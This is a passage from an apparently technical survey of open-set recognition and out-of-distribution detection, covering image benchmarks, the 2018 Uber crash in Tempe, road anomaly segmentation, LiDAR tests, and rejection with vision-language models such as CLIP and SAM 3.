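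NINCO has 5,879 images. Even the best combination of network and score accepted 98% of its Galápagos fur seals, which resemble sea lions, and 84% of its doughnuts, which resemble bagels. A separate set of artificial images tests for simple failures, such as a covered or broken camera. One network accepted every plain black, white and grey image when scored with the Mahalanobis distance, but rejected them all when scored with MSP.

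### What newer benchmarks have changed

The first version of OpenOOD (2022) removed overlapping images from its CIFAR tests, including 1,207 TinyImageNet pictures that show CIFAR-10 classes, but it let some classes appear in both the training outliers and the test. Version 1.5 keeps the classes for training, tuning and testing separate. This separation matters a lot for OpenGAN because its designers had chosen its discriminator using the same unknown classes they tested it on. With separate classes, OpenGAN's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 53.7% against similar unknowns and 54.6% against dissimilar ones, barely above chance.

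OpenOOD version 1.5 reports results for "near" and "far" unknowns separately. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 is near and SVHN is far. This brings out-of-distribution detection closer to open-set recognition, since the near group includes images from the same source as the known images. But for ImageNet, the near group combines NINCO with the hard half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, so it still includes many known objects.

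Full-spectrum tests also count damaged photographs and drawings of known classes as known. On ImageNet, this lowered the AUROC of MSP against near unknowns from 76.0% to 60.8%. Zhang and colleagues argue that a detector shouldn't reject a blurry dog, because it is still a dog. But closed-set accuracy on the expanded set was only 54%, so many of those rejections would have prevented a wrong label. Method papers have started to use such tests. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports full-spectrum results, and *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) counts ObjectNet's photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings as known.

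Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, apply the same kinds of damage to known and unknown images, so the damage can't be used to tell them apart. They study methods that keep adjusting a network to the images it receives in use. One of these, Tent, makes the network more confident in its predictions. On damaged CIFAR-10 images, it raised accuracy from 81.7% to 85.3%, but AUROC for separating them from equally damaged house numbers fell from 77.9% to 70.0%. UniEnt, which is designed to make the network less confident on images that seem unknown, raised both.

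The hardest recent test comes from labelling errors in ImageNet. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) relabelled the 50,000 images that researchers use to test ImageNet classifiers, and showed that errors in the original labels carry over into test sets built from these images. The new labels left 2,597 images without a class. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) rechecked these and found that 962 did show a known class, 980 were too unclear to decide and 655 showed something else. One of the 655 shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

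The table shows FPR95 for the best of 21 scores on each test set. Every score uses EVA02-L, a large network with an accuracy of 91.5%.

| Unknown images | Number | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 10,000 | 1.2% |
| Cleaned samples of 11 older sets | 2,715 | 12.2% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 49,000 | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% |

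The known and unknown images in Fi-ImageNet-1k went through the same collection process, so the network can't use differences in source to tell them apart. But the 65% error rate is not typical for new classes, because the people who labelled ImageNet had already mislabelled every one of the unknown images. ImageNet's training images probably contain similar mistakes, so the network has probably learned to accept some of these objects.

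Pretraining makes the other rows harder to interpret. EVA02-L was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which supplies the unknown classes for both ImageNet-OOD and the Semantic Shift Benchmark. Krumpl and colleagues warn that this overlap can inflate results, and they avoid the problem by using their own photographs from a sorting machine. The effect may be small, since Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K didn't particularly favour the NINCO classes that overlap with it.

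### Choosing a test

Wang and colleagues give the example of a car whose vision system learned to recognise other cars in daylight. The system needs to detect a bicycle because it is a new class, and nightfall because darkness may make the system's labels less reliable. An engineer can't tell from a test that mixes the two which one the system will detect. The two goals can also conflict, since a car at night still belongs to a known class.

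One way to settle this is a measure, proposed by Wang and colleagues, that rewards accepting an image if the classifier labels it correctly and rejecting it if not. Whether a dark photograph of a car should be accepted therefore depends on the label the classifier gives it. The ImageNet-OOD paper tested detectors in a similar way, and maximum softmax probability (MSP) beat all the newer scores.

| Practical question | Suitable test |
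|---|---|
| Will the system notice a new kind of object seen through the same camera? | Held-out classes from the same source, after checking for known objects |
| Will it still accept known objects in fog or at night? | A full-spectrum test |
| Will it warn that conditions have changed? | Known classes with a changed look, counted as images to flag |
| Will it reject images that have nothing to do with its task? | Far unknowns, such as house numbers for CIFAR-10, and plain black or white images |
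| Will it withhold wrong labels, whatever the cause? | New classes and misclassified known images together, counted as images to reject |

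## How well are unknown objects found in road scenes?

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car with a human operator at the wheel struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how Uber's software labelled the woman from the moment it first detected her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
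|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's way |

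The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It never labelled the woman a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It treated "other" objects as standing still and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. By the time it predicted a collision, it could no longer steer around her. It then held back braking for one second to check that the hazard was real, because Uber was worried about false alarms. The operator had been looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show, and the car hit the woman at about 63 km/h.

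The crash resembles an open-set failure because the software failed to assign a consistent label to something that probably looked unlike its usual examples. But pedestrians and bicycles were both known classes, so this was mainly a failure to recognise known things in an unusual combination. The software could also label an object "unknown" and did so several times, which made matters worse because of how the rest of the system handled that label.

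The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact. Within the software's braking limits, it could have stopped in about 42 metres. To do so, it had to detect that something was moving towards its lane, whatever the object's class. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

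### Labelling every pixel

A driving system needs to know where an object is as well as what it is. Semantic segmentation provides both by labelling every pixel of an image. Researchers often train segmentation networks on Cityscapes, whose street scenes have 19 labelled classes, such as road, car, person and sky. A mattress lying on the road belongs to none of them, but an ordinary network still gives each of its pixels one of the 19 labels.

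The simplest remedy is to compute the maximum softmax probability (MSP) for each pixel and flag the pixels where it is low. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *OoDDINO* that this works badly at the borders of objects. A pixel on the edge of a car contains evidence for both car and road, so the network might give each of them 50%. If it labels the middle of the mattress as road with 70%, any threshold that catches the mattress also flags the outline of every car. The pickup halfway between automobile and truck caused the same problem for whole images, but in road scenes the problem occurs along every edge.

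Using a single threshold for the whole image also causes errors, because a strict one flags patches of background and a lenient one finds only fragments of the mattress. *OoDDINO* therefore first draws boxes around suspicious objects, then uses separate thresholds inside and outside them. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also describes false alarms on sky and trees, which are known classes but vary a lot in colour and texture.

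### Rejecting a region that no class claims

Newer methods build on networks such as Mask2Former, which divides an image into regions before naming them. It typically produces 100 masks. Mask $i$ gives each pixel $x$ a value $m_i(x)$ between 0 and 1 for how surely the pixel belongs to its region, and a probability $c_i(k)$ that the region shows class $k$. Together they determine how strongly each class claims the pixel:

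$$P_k(x) = \sum_i c_i(k)\, m_i(x)$$

Mask2Anomaly (2023) flags pixels whose highest score for any known class is low. RbA (2023), short for "rejected by all", flags regions with low scores for every known class. Both benefit because a pixel's class scores don't have to add up to 1, as in these invented numbers.

| Pixel | Claim of road | Claim of car | Highest claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
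| Open road | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Edge of a car | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Mattress | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

A threshold of 0.3 on the highest class score marks the mattress as unknown but not the edge of the car, and the sum of the scores separates them even more clearly. If the scores for the two classes were scaled to add up to 100%, the mattress would be 67% road and would be rated more familiar than the edge of the car.

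The method fails if the network labels the mattress as road or as a vehicle with high confidence. Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, instead look for holes in the area that their network marks as road. They noticed that the network's 20th mask consistently covers the road, so they fill in its outline and treat any holes as possible obstacles. A vision-language model then discards the holes that contain known objects such as cars.

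### Scores on Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan

Unknown objects cover few pixels, so AUROC overstates how well a system finds them. Suppose an obstacle fills 2,000 of the 2.1 million pixels in an image. A threshold that flags 95% of the obstacle and only 1% of everything else wrongly flags about 21,000 pixels, so only 8% of the flagged pixels are correct. Researchers therefore prefer average precision (AP), which averages the share of flagged pixels that are correct over all levels of recall. They also report FPR95, defined here as the share of known pixels that the system flags when it catches 95% of the unknown ones. This reverses the roles of known and unknown from earlier sections.

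Fishyscapes has two parts. One has 100 validation photographs from Lost and Found, a dataset of small obstacles on real roads. The other, Static, has 30 validation images made by pasting objects onto Cityscapes scenes. On the Lost and Found part, Yan and Elger list an AP of 6.0% for MSP and 70.6% for residual pattern learning (RPL), a 2023 method unrelated to reciprocal point learning. It trains an extra network on pasted objects to detect how they differ from known ones. Yan and Elger's method reaches 75.0% without this training. On Static, the order reverses, with 92.5% for residual pattern learning and 65.4% for theirs. Training on pasted objects evidently helps most when the test objects are also pasted.

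SegmentMeIfYouCan keeps the labels of its test images hidden. Its anomaly track has 100 test images of varied unknown objects, and its obstacle track has 327 images of small hazards, some at night or in bad weather. He and colleagues (2026) compare image regions with text descriptions of the 19 known classes to reduce false alarms on sky and trees. In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) train a network on more than 6,000 images in which they moved roadside objects onto the road. The table also includes PixOOD, which compares small patches of an image with typical patches of each known class and needs no examples of unknown objects.

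| Method | Anomaly: AP | Anomaly: FPR95 | Obstacle: AP | Obstacle: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP (early baseline) | 28.0% | 72.0% | 15.7% | 16.6% |
| Mask2Anomaly (2023) | 88.7% | 14.6% | 93.3% | 0.2% |
| RbA (2023) | 90.9% | 11.6% | 91.8% | 0.5% |
| PixOOD (2026) | 68.9% | 54.3% | 88.9% | 0.3% |
| He and colleagues (2026) | 95.1% | 3.5% | 91.0% | 0.6% |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.6% | 2.5% | 90.6% | 0.1% |

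Most of the improvement had come by 2023. Since then, FPR95 on the anomaly track has fallen much further, but none of the three newer methods in the table beats Mask2Anomaly's AP on obstacles. The table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the rejection rule, because the networks and training data changed as well. LARAD, for example, starts from DINOv2 and trains on pasted objects and other artificial road anomalies. On another test, RoadAnomaly, its AP was 89.4% with pasted objects alone and 94.1% with all its training data.

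PixOOD's low score on the anomaly track is also a poor predictor of its performance on other datasets. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, Mu and colleagues list PixOOD at 93.6% and LARAD at 77.8%. They suggest that LARAD is less sensitive to very small obstacles because it relies on the layout of the scene. However, they list Mask2Anomaly at 46.0%, while Yan and Elger list it at 69.4%, so the figures in Mu and colleagues' comparison may not all come from the same images.

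LARAD also uses "unknown" broadly enough to include familiar objects in dangerous places. A traffic cone in the driving lane is dangerous because of where it is, even if the network knows what a cone looks like. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction with a fallen tree, which still belongs to the known class "vegetation". A pure open-set method should label the tree as vegetation and not reject it as unknown.

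### Laser scans are harder

*Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) introduced a test for LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. The dataset has 72 driving sequences, including 51 for testing and 19 for validation. Some of its unknown objects appeared in ordinary traffic, and the researchers placed others, including buckets, chairs and surfboards, on the road.

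*Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists early results on the validation sequences. An ensemble of separately trained networks had an AUROC of 90.9% but an AP of only 6.9%. It found 18% of the unknown objects and, judging by its other object-level scores, reported about 15 false objects for each real one it found. A method that estimates uncertainty with less computation, by running one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, had an AP of 0.2%.

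The dataset's makers conclude that anomaly segmentation is much less advanced for LiDAR than for camera images. They suggest using the dataset to test methods that combine several scans over time, or LiDAR with cameras. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the dataset alongside SemanticKITTI, an older collection that has no dedicated unknown objects, so objects with catch-all labels such as "other-object" serve as the unknowns.

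### Is it fast enough?

LARAD processes 13.8 images a second on a powerful desktop graphics card, so a car travelling at 72 km/h (20 metres a second) moves about 1.5 metres between results. Mu and colleagues list 5.5 images a second for RbA and 4.6 for residual pattern learning, but those measurements come from different hardware.

de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, set a target of 25 images a second. With a small version of DINOv2, the original PixOOD code managed only about 4 on a computer designed for vehicles and robots, largely because it calculated its final score on the main processor. They moved that step to the graphics processor and compiled the whole system for the hardware, which raised the speed to 75 images a second, and to 182 on a desktop card. These times leave out loading and preparing the image.

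The speeds apply to images 640 pixels wide, but the team measured accuracy on Lost and Found at 2,048 pixels. Shrinking an image that much reduces a 32-pixel-wide obstacle to 10 pixels, smaller than the network's 14-pixel patches. On a railway test with artificial obstacles, AP was 46.8% at 896 pixels and 39.5% at 640. The vehicle computer still processed 35 images a second at 896 pixels, so the larger size seems the better choice there.

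### Why detectors overlook unknown objects

An object detector draws a box around each object and labels it. Many detectors first propose regions that might contain an object, then classify each region or dismiss it as background. A detector may therefore give an unknown object a known label, as an image classifier would, or never propose a box for it.

In *Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) trace the second error to the training data. Common datasets label only some of the objects in each picture. If a training photograph contains an unlabelled mattress, the detector learns that mattresses are background. To avoid this, they train the proposal step without class labels, so that it scores a box only by how well it fits an object's position and shape.

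Dhamija and colleagues studied the first error in 2020, in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*. They found that modern detectors label unknown objects as known ones with high confidence. Their measure, wilderness impact (WI), compares precision on known classes with and without unknown objects in the test:

$$\text{WI} = \frac{P_{\text{known only}}}{P_{\text{known and unknown}}} - 1$$

Suppose a detector draws 100 boxes on pictures without unknown objects, and 80 are correct. Adding unknown objects produces 20 more boxes, all wrongly labeled as known classes, so precision falls from 80% to 67% and WI is 0.2. The absolute open-set error (A-OSE) is the number of unknown objects given a known label, here 20.

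Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022), in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*, show that on both measures, the ranking of methods can change with the confidence threshold. Neither measures whether a detector finds unknown objects, so a detector that missed all of them would have a perfect score of 0 on both.

### What counts as an object?

Measuring how many unknown objects a detector finds requires a list of them, and Hosoya and colleagues argue that nobody can make one. A car is an object, but its tyres, mirrors and headlights might be too, depending on the purpose. Image classification avoids this problem because someone has already chosen the picture to classify.

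One study proposes limiting the unknown classes to a broader category the detector already handles, such as vehicles or traffic signs. This makes it clear which boxes the detector should draw, so average precision (AP) can measure how well it finds unknown objects. The study compared OpenDet, one of the best open-set detectors at the time, with two ordinary detectors that label an object "unknown" when its two highest class scores are too close together.

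| Detector | Unknown animals | Unknown vehicles | Unknown traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDet | 33.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Ordinary detector (Faster R-CNN) | 34.2% | 15.9% | 3.0% |
| Ordinary detector (FCOS) | 41.8% | 18.7% | 4.4% |

OpenDet came first in only one of the table's three groups, signs, and its AP there was 9.9%, which is still too low to be useful, compared with 51.8% for known signs. It also came first on a separate test with unknown bird species, at 27.0% against 24.7% for FCOS. The narrower task suits a system that has to notice foreign traffic signs, but it doesn't help with a mattress on the road, which belongs to no category the designer would have listed.

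### Generated objects on real streets

Open-vocabulary detectors accept a text prompt in place of a fixed list of classes, so a user can search for any "object". *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such prompts are enough to find strange things on the road. The researchers took 179 Lost and Found photographs, each with one fairly large obstacle, and used an image generator to replace the obstacle with something odd, using prompts that combined up to four random nouns. After they removed failed images by hand, 3,539 remained. The table shows how many objects Grounding DINO, the best of the detectors on the real photographs, missed with different prompts.

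| Prompt | Real objects missed | Generated objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| "object" | 25 of 179 (14%) | 582 of 3,539 (16%) |
| "object on the street" | 17 (9%) | 934 (26%) |
| "obstacle on the street" | 61 (34%) | 1,356 (38%) |
| "something on the street" | 79 (44%) | 1,921 (54%) |

Faster R-CNN, trained on 80 everyday classes, missed 79% of the real objects, so open vocabulary helps a lot. But the differences between prompts are worrying, since all four seem to mean much the same thing. With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO drew about ten boxes per real photograph that did not match the obstacle. Many of these may not be mistakes, because a parked car is an object too. The count depends on the same unclear definition that Hosoya and colleagues criticised.

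An object's position affected detection more than its type did. When Mütze and colleagues put different objects in the same place, the detector tended to miss them in the same scenes. They then chose several scenes and generated 2,000 versions of each, with objects at random points on the road. The misses clustered in certain areas, even when every object was a robot. These blind spots differed between scenes, prompts and detectors, so an engineer can't map them just once. Generated objects may blend in better in some places than in others, which would exaggerate the effect.

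### What the scores leave out about driving

On Lost and Found, the standard score counts only pixels on and around the road. De Martino and colleagues also scored whole images, because a deployed system has to process everything in the camera's view. PixOOD's AP fell from 87.5% to 0.2%, and its FPR95 rose from 1.8% to 70.5%. They attribute the worse scores entirely to false alarms away from the road. Some of these may be real objects outside the 19 classes, since Mütze and colleagues note that the dataset does not label every object. A car could ignore alarms away from the road, but it would depend on another part of the system to find the road correctly, and would get no warning of an object about to roll onto the road.

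Pixel scores also give more weight to large objects. If a sofa fills 9,900 pixels of an image and a brick fills 100, a system that finds only the sofa has caught 99% of the unknown pixels. The brick may be small only because it is far away, which is when a warning would be most useful. Object-level scores, like those for the LiDAR dataset, count both objects equally. But they also count a brick the same as an empty plastic bag, which a car can safely drive over.

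Most of these tests score each image separately, so they would miss a failure like the one in Tempe, where the system kept relabeling the object and discarded its record of the object's movement each time. They also don't test what the car does after it rejects an object. Braking hard for every alarm would be dangerous in traffic, but waiting to confirm each one uses up the time needed to stop. Huang and colleagues add that ordinary road users can be as critical to safety as anomalies, such as when a car in the next lane cuts in.

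## Do models that accept any class name still need to reject?

Most of the classifiers discussed so far learned a fixed list of classes in training, while a vision-language model takes its list from the user. Developers train the model on an enormous collection of images and captions from the internet, which probably includes bicycles, mattresses and porcupines, and the user can add any of these to the list by typing a word. But the model still picks its answer from that list, which may not include the class of the next image.

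### Choosing the closest name

OpenAI's CLIP (2021) is the best-known model of this kind. One network, the image encoder, turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. A second, the text encoder, does the same for a phrase such as "a photo of a truck". Training moves each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions.

To classify a picture, the system compares its embedding $v$ with the embedding $w_c$ of each name on the list. It measures their cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them, and picks the name with the highest value. Softmax can turn the similarities into probabilities:

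$$p_c = \frac{e^{\cos(v,\, w_c)/t}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(v,\, w_j)/t}}$$

The constant $t$ is small (0.01 here), so small differences in similarity become large differences in probability. The table gives invented similarities for a photograph of a bicycle, first with the four vehicle names on the list, then with "bicycle" added.

| | Automobile | Truck | Airplane | Ship | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
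| Cosine similarity | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Probability, four names | 87.4% | 11.8% | 0.6% | 0.2% | – |
| Probability, five names | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The model has the information to recognise a bicycle, but when given four class names, it classifies the bicycle as an automobile almost as confidently as the small vehicle network did.

### Testing every image twice

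Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic test of this problem in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*. They define an unknown class as one missing from the user's list, even if the model saw it in training. They ran six classifiers, including CLIP, twice on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, once with all 1,000 class names on the list and once with the image's own class name removed. Every answer in the second run is wrong, so a good rejection score should separate those answers from the correct ones in the first run.

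With a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers, only 46% to 58% of the accepted answers were correct, even with the best score for each classifier. With a threshold strict enough for 95% of accepted answers to be correct, no classifier kept more than about 11% of its correct answers.

These percentages depend on the mix, because every image is tested once without its class name on the list. CLIP accepted about 69% of the images whose name was missing (its false positive rate), and LanguageBind, the best of the six, accepted 53%. If only one image in ten lacked its name, the same CLIP threshold would give a precision of about 89%, ignoring mistakes between listed classes. The test is also hard because ImageNet has more than 100 dog breeds, so removing one breed's name leaves many close substitutes on the list.

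For CLIP, the raw cosine similarity was a worse rejection score than the softmax probability, with an AUROC of 72% compared to 80%. In ordinary classifiers, the raw logit is often a better score than the softmax probability, probably because logits also reflect the length of the feature vector, which cosine similarity leaves out.

Miller and colleagues also tested seven detectors that accept any class name, using 4,952 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset. For each photograph, they removed the names of all the objects labelled in it from the list given to the detector. The detectors still drew between about 20 and 300 boxes per image, all of them errors. Four of the seven averaged exactly 100 or 300 boxes, which suggests that they return a fixed number whatever the picture shows. The scores of these boxes therefore matter more than their number, and the scores weren't low enough to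 separate the errors from correct boxes. A score threshold that kept 95% of the correct boxes gave a precision of only 6% to 22%.

Vaze and colleagues found that more accurate ordinary networks were also better at rejection. The same was true of the six classifiers but not of the detectors, among which ViLD was the most accurate and the worst at rejection. Part of the link among the classifiers comes from measuring rejection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which rises when there are more correct answers to find. AUROC doesn't have this problem, and it also tended to be higher for the more accurate classifiers, though SigLIP, with an accuracy of 76%, had an AUROC of only 81%.

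### Why not list every noun?

Giving a model more class names leaves fewer classes unknown, but Miller and colleagues found that both accuracy and rejection got worse as the list grew. They added names from WordNet that were related to ImageNet's classes, but not too closely.

Every added name is another chance for a wrong name to score highest. Suppose each added name has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring higher than the right name. With 1,000 extra names, about 10% of the images that the model would have labelled correctly get a wrong label, and with 10,000 extra names, about 63% do. These chances aren't independent for real names, but errors still increase as the list grows. A longer list also makes an image whose true name is still missing more likely to closely match some other name, and so to score like an image whose name is on the list.

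A full dictionary would also contain many correct names for the same picture. "Vehicle", "wheel" and "bicycle" all fit a photograph of a bicycle, and the user may want only one of them.

### Names for everything else

Another option is to add names that stand for "none of these" and reject any image that matches one of them best. Miller and colleagues tried two versions. One adds random strings of two to eight letters, such as "braxl", and the other adds random embeddings with the same average and spread as the real names' embeddings. The table shows some of the results. The third column counts how many of the 50,000 images whose true names were missing from the list still got a listed name before any threshold was applied. The last column gives the precision at a threshold that keeps 95% of the remaining correct answers.

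| Model and additions | Accuracy | Wrongly named | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1% | 50,000 | 46.2% |
| CLIP, 2,500 random words | 57.3% | 35,092 | 49.8% |
| LanguageBind | 78.5% | 50,000 | 54.7% |
| LanguageBind, 2,500 random words | 69.1% | 21,230 | 68.2% |
| LanguageBind, 2,500 random embeddings | 78.4% | 49,032 | 55.1% |
| SigLIP | 75.7% | 50,000 | 52.1% |
| SigLIP, 2,500 random embeddings | 21.1% | 2,258 | 83.9% |

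Adding random words helped LanguageBind a lot, but its precision overstates the gain. The words had already removed 12% of its correct answers, so the threshold kept only about 84% of its original correct answers. For some models, the added words mostly removed errors with low scores, which a threshold would have removed anyway.

The detector results show that a rejection measure can be very misleading on its own. With 100 random embeddings added, a detector called Detic reached 100% on all three of the study's precision-recall measures and made no open-set errors, but it correctly found only 371 objects, down from 14,670. OV-DETR had the best trade-off. Adding the embeddings cut its open-set errors by about three quarters and lowered its average precision on known classes only from 43.0% to 42.6%.

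Later methods replace the random strings with mined negative labels, which are real words from a large dictionary. They choose words whose embeddings lie far from those of all the known names, then score an image by the share of probability that the known names receive:

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{c \,\in\, \text{known}} e^{\cos(v,\, w_c)/t}}{\sum_{c \,\in\, \text{known}} e^{\cos(v,\, w_c)/t} + \sum_{n \,\in\, \text{negative}} e^{\cos(v,\, w_n)/t}}$$

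If "saddle" is among the mined words and has a similarity of 0.25 to the bicycle photograph, the four vehicle names together get only about 5% of the probability. The system therefore rejects the bicycle, even though nobody listed "bicycle".

Using only distant words as negatives also weakens this method. "Lorry" can't be a negative, because trucks could match it instead of "truck" and be rejected. But a rule that excludes every word close to "truck" probably excludes "bus" too, so "truck" is still the best match for a bus.

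### When the missing name has a close neighbour

*Beyond Retraining* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens with Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects. When "computer" was on the list and "keyboard" was not, CLIP assigned nearly all the keyboards to "computer". It confused more than half of the unknown classes with a particular known class in this way. The researchers argue against retraining the model to separate such images from the known class, because keyboards are related to computers and forcing them apart damages what the model has learned.

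Their method leaves the model unchanged and works on a whole batch of unlabelled test images. It measures how evenly each image's probability is spread over the known names. It transforms these values to make them less lopsided, fits two bell curves to them, and puts the threshold midway between the curves' averages. Next it takes the images that are most clearly unknown and finds the main directions in which their embeddings vary. It partly removes those directions from every image's embedding, then scores all the images again.

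Li and colleagues report that, on nine benchmarks and with three vision-language models, this approach matched or beat methods that retrain the model. The threshold adapts to each batch, which helps because the best fixed threshold varied considerably between datasets. But fitting two bell curves makes sense only if the batch contains a fair number of both known and unknown images. If only one image in a thousand were unknown, there would be almost nothing to fit the second curve to.

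Adapting a model with an incomplete list of class names can strengthen its bias toward the listed names. *Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (Qin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that train on their own guesses for unlabelled images. If the list lacks names for some classes in those images, the model trains on wrong labels for them, and it tends to keep using the listed names even after the user adds the missing ones.

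### Asking whether it is there at all

A model can also consider one name at a time and decide whether the picture contains it. SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object in an image or video. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, split this task in two. One output, the presence score, estimates whether the phrase fits anything in the picture. The model also has 200 candidate objects, each with its own score for how well it matches if the phrase does fit something. The final score is the product:

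$$p(\text{object } i \text{ matches}) = p(\text{phrase is present}) \times p(\text{object } i \text{ matches} \mid \text{phrase is present})$$

Suppose a user searches for "truck" in a street scene with a bus but no truck. The bus, as the best candidate, might get a match score of 0.8. If the presence score is 0.1, their product is 0.08, far below the usual threshold of 0.5, so SAM 3 returns nothing. SAM 3 separates the two scores because presence depends on the whole scene, while finding an object's outline depends on local detail. The match scores are therefore trained only on pictures that contain something matching the phrase.

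Carion and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient to measure decisions about whether an object was present. The coefficient is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for chance. Adding the presence score raised the coefficient from 0.77 to 0.82, but the F-measure for outlining objects that were present fell from 65.4% to 63.4%.

The choice of training phrases had a much larger effect. A hard negative is a phrase that fits nothing in the image but for which an earlier version of SAM 3 still outlined something. The researchers varied the number of hard negatives per image, using a lighter model and shorter training than for the released version. The combined score is the product of the other two results.

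| Hard negatives per image | Presence (correlation) | Outlining (F-measure) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 62.4% | 28.3 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 62.9% | 39.4 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 62.4% | 41.8 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 62.8% | 43.0 |

Nearly all of the gain came from better decisions about whether an object was present, while outlining hardly changed. The first five phrases provided most of the gain. This fits the auxiliary moth results, where training on close relatives of the known species helped the classifier reject other new species. SAM 3's developers, however, could find the most useful negatives automatically by looking for the model's mistakes.

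The released SAM 3 model reached a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.94 for people. When Carion and colleagues replaced its presence score with the judgement of a separate language model they had trained to check the results, the combined score rose from 54.0 to 61.2. They also acknowledge that SAM 3 struggles with fine distinctions in unfamiliar fields, such as types of aircraft, without further training.

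Returning nothing is also different from answering "unknown". If a user searches for cars, trucks and people in a picture of a mattress on the road, SAM 3 may correctly find none of them, but its output won't show that there is an object on the road.

### The other names in the query

Many detectors read all the class names together, so the result for one name can depend on the others. In road scenes, Grounding DINO missed different objects when the prompt changed. In *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite error, detecting a person who isn't there. When drones are searching a forest for missing people, this error could send rescuers to the wrong place.

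The researchers ran four detectors on 4,400 forest images without people, nearly all of which contained things such as a jacket or a bag on the ground. One query was just "person", and the other added clothes, hat, shoes, gloves and bag. The table shows the number of false "person" boxes with a score of at least 0.25, before and after the researchers trained the detectors on forest images.

| Detector | "Person" only | All six names | "Person" only, trained | All six names, trained |
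|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 3,977 | 1,467 | 5,172 | 301 |
| GLIP | 89,942 | 91,457 | 27,913 | 3,172 |
| OmDet-Turbo | 3,686 | 2,642 | 3,790 | 1,375 |
| OWLv2 | 0 | 0 | 216 | 216 |

With only "person" on the list, 74% of untrained Grounding DINO's false boxes coincided with a labelled belonging. The detector apparently labelled a jacket as a person because the list had no better name for it. Adding names to the list removed about 25,000 of trained GLIP's false boxes, but only about 4,000 of these were on belongings, so the lack of a better name can't be the whole explanation. Processing the names together probably also changes the scores of background areas. OWLv2 scores each name separately, so adding names did not change its false alarms. It had none before training, partly because its scores were generally low. At a threshold of 0.5, it found no people even in images that contained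 them.

The five extra names helped here because they described things in the pictures, which gave the detector a correct alternative. Longer lists hurt in the ImageNet experiment because most names from a dictionary only compete with the correct one.

Adding even well-chosen names can make a detector miss real targets. At a threshold of 0.5, before training on forest images, OmDet-Turbo missed up to 36% of the people it had found with "person" alone when other names were added. After that training, it missed at most 2.3%. Kim and colleagues also tried synonyms for the target, but they measured average precision, not false alarms. Replacing "person" with "hiker" in the six-name query cut the average precision of GLIP, also without forest training, from 57% to 22%. The other three detectors changed by less than two points.

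### Models that answer in words

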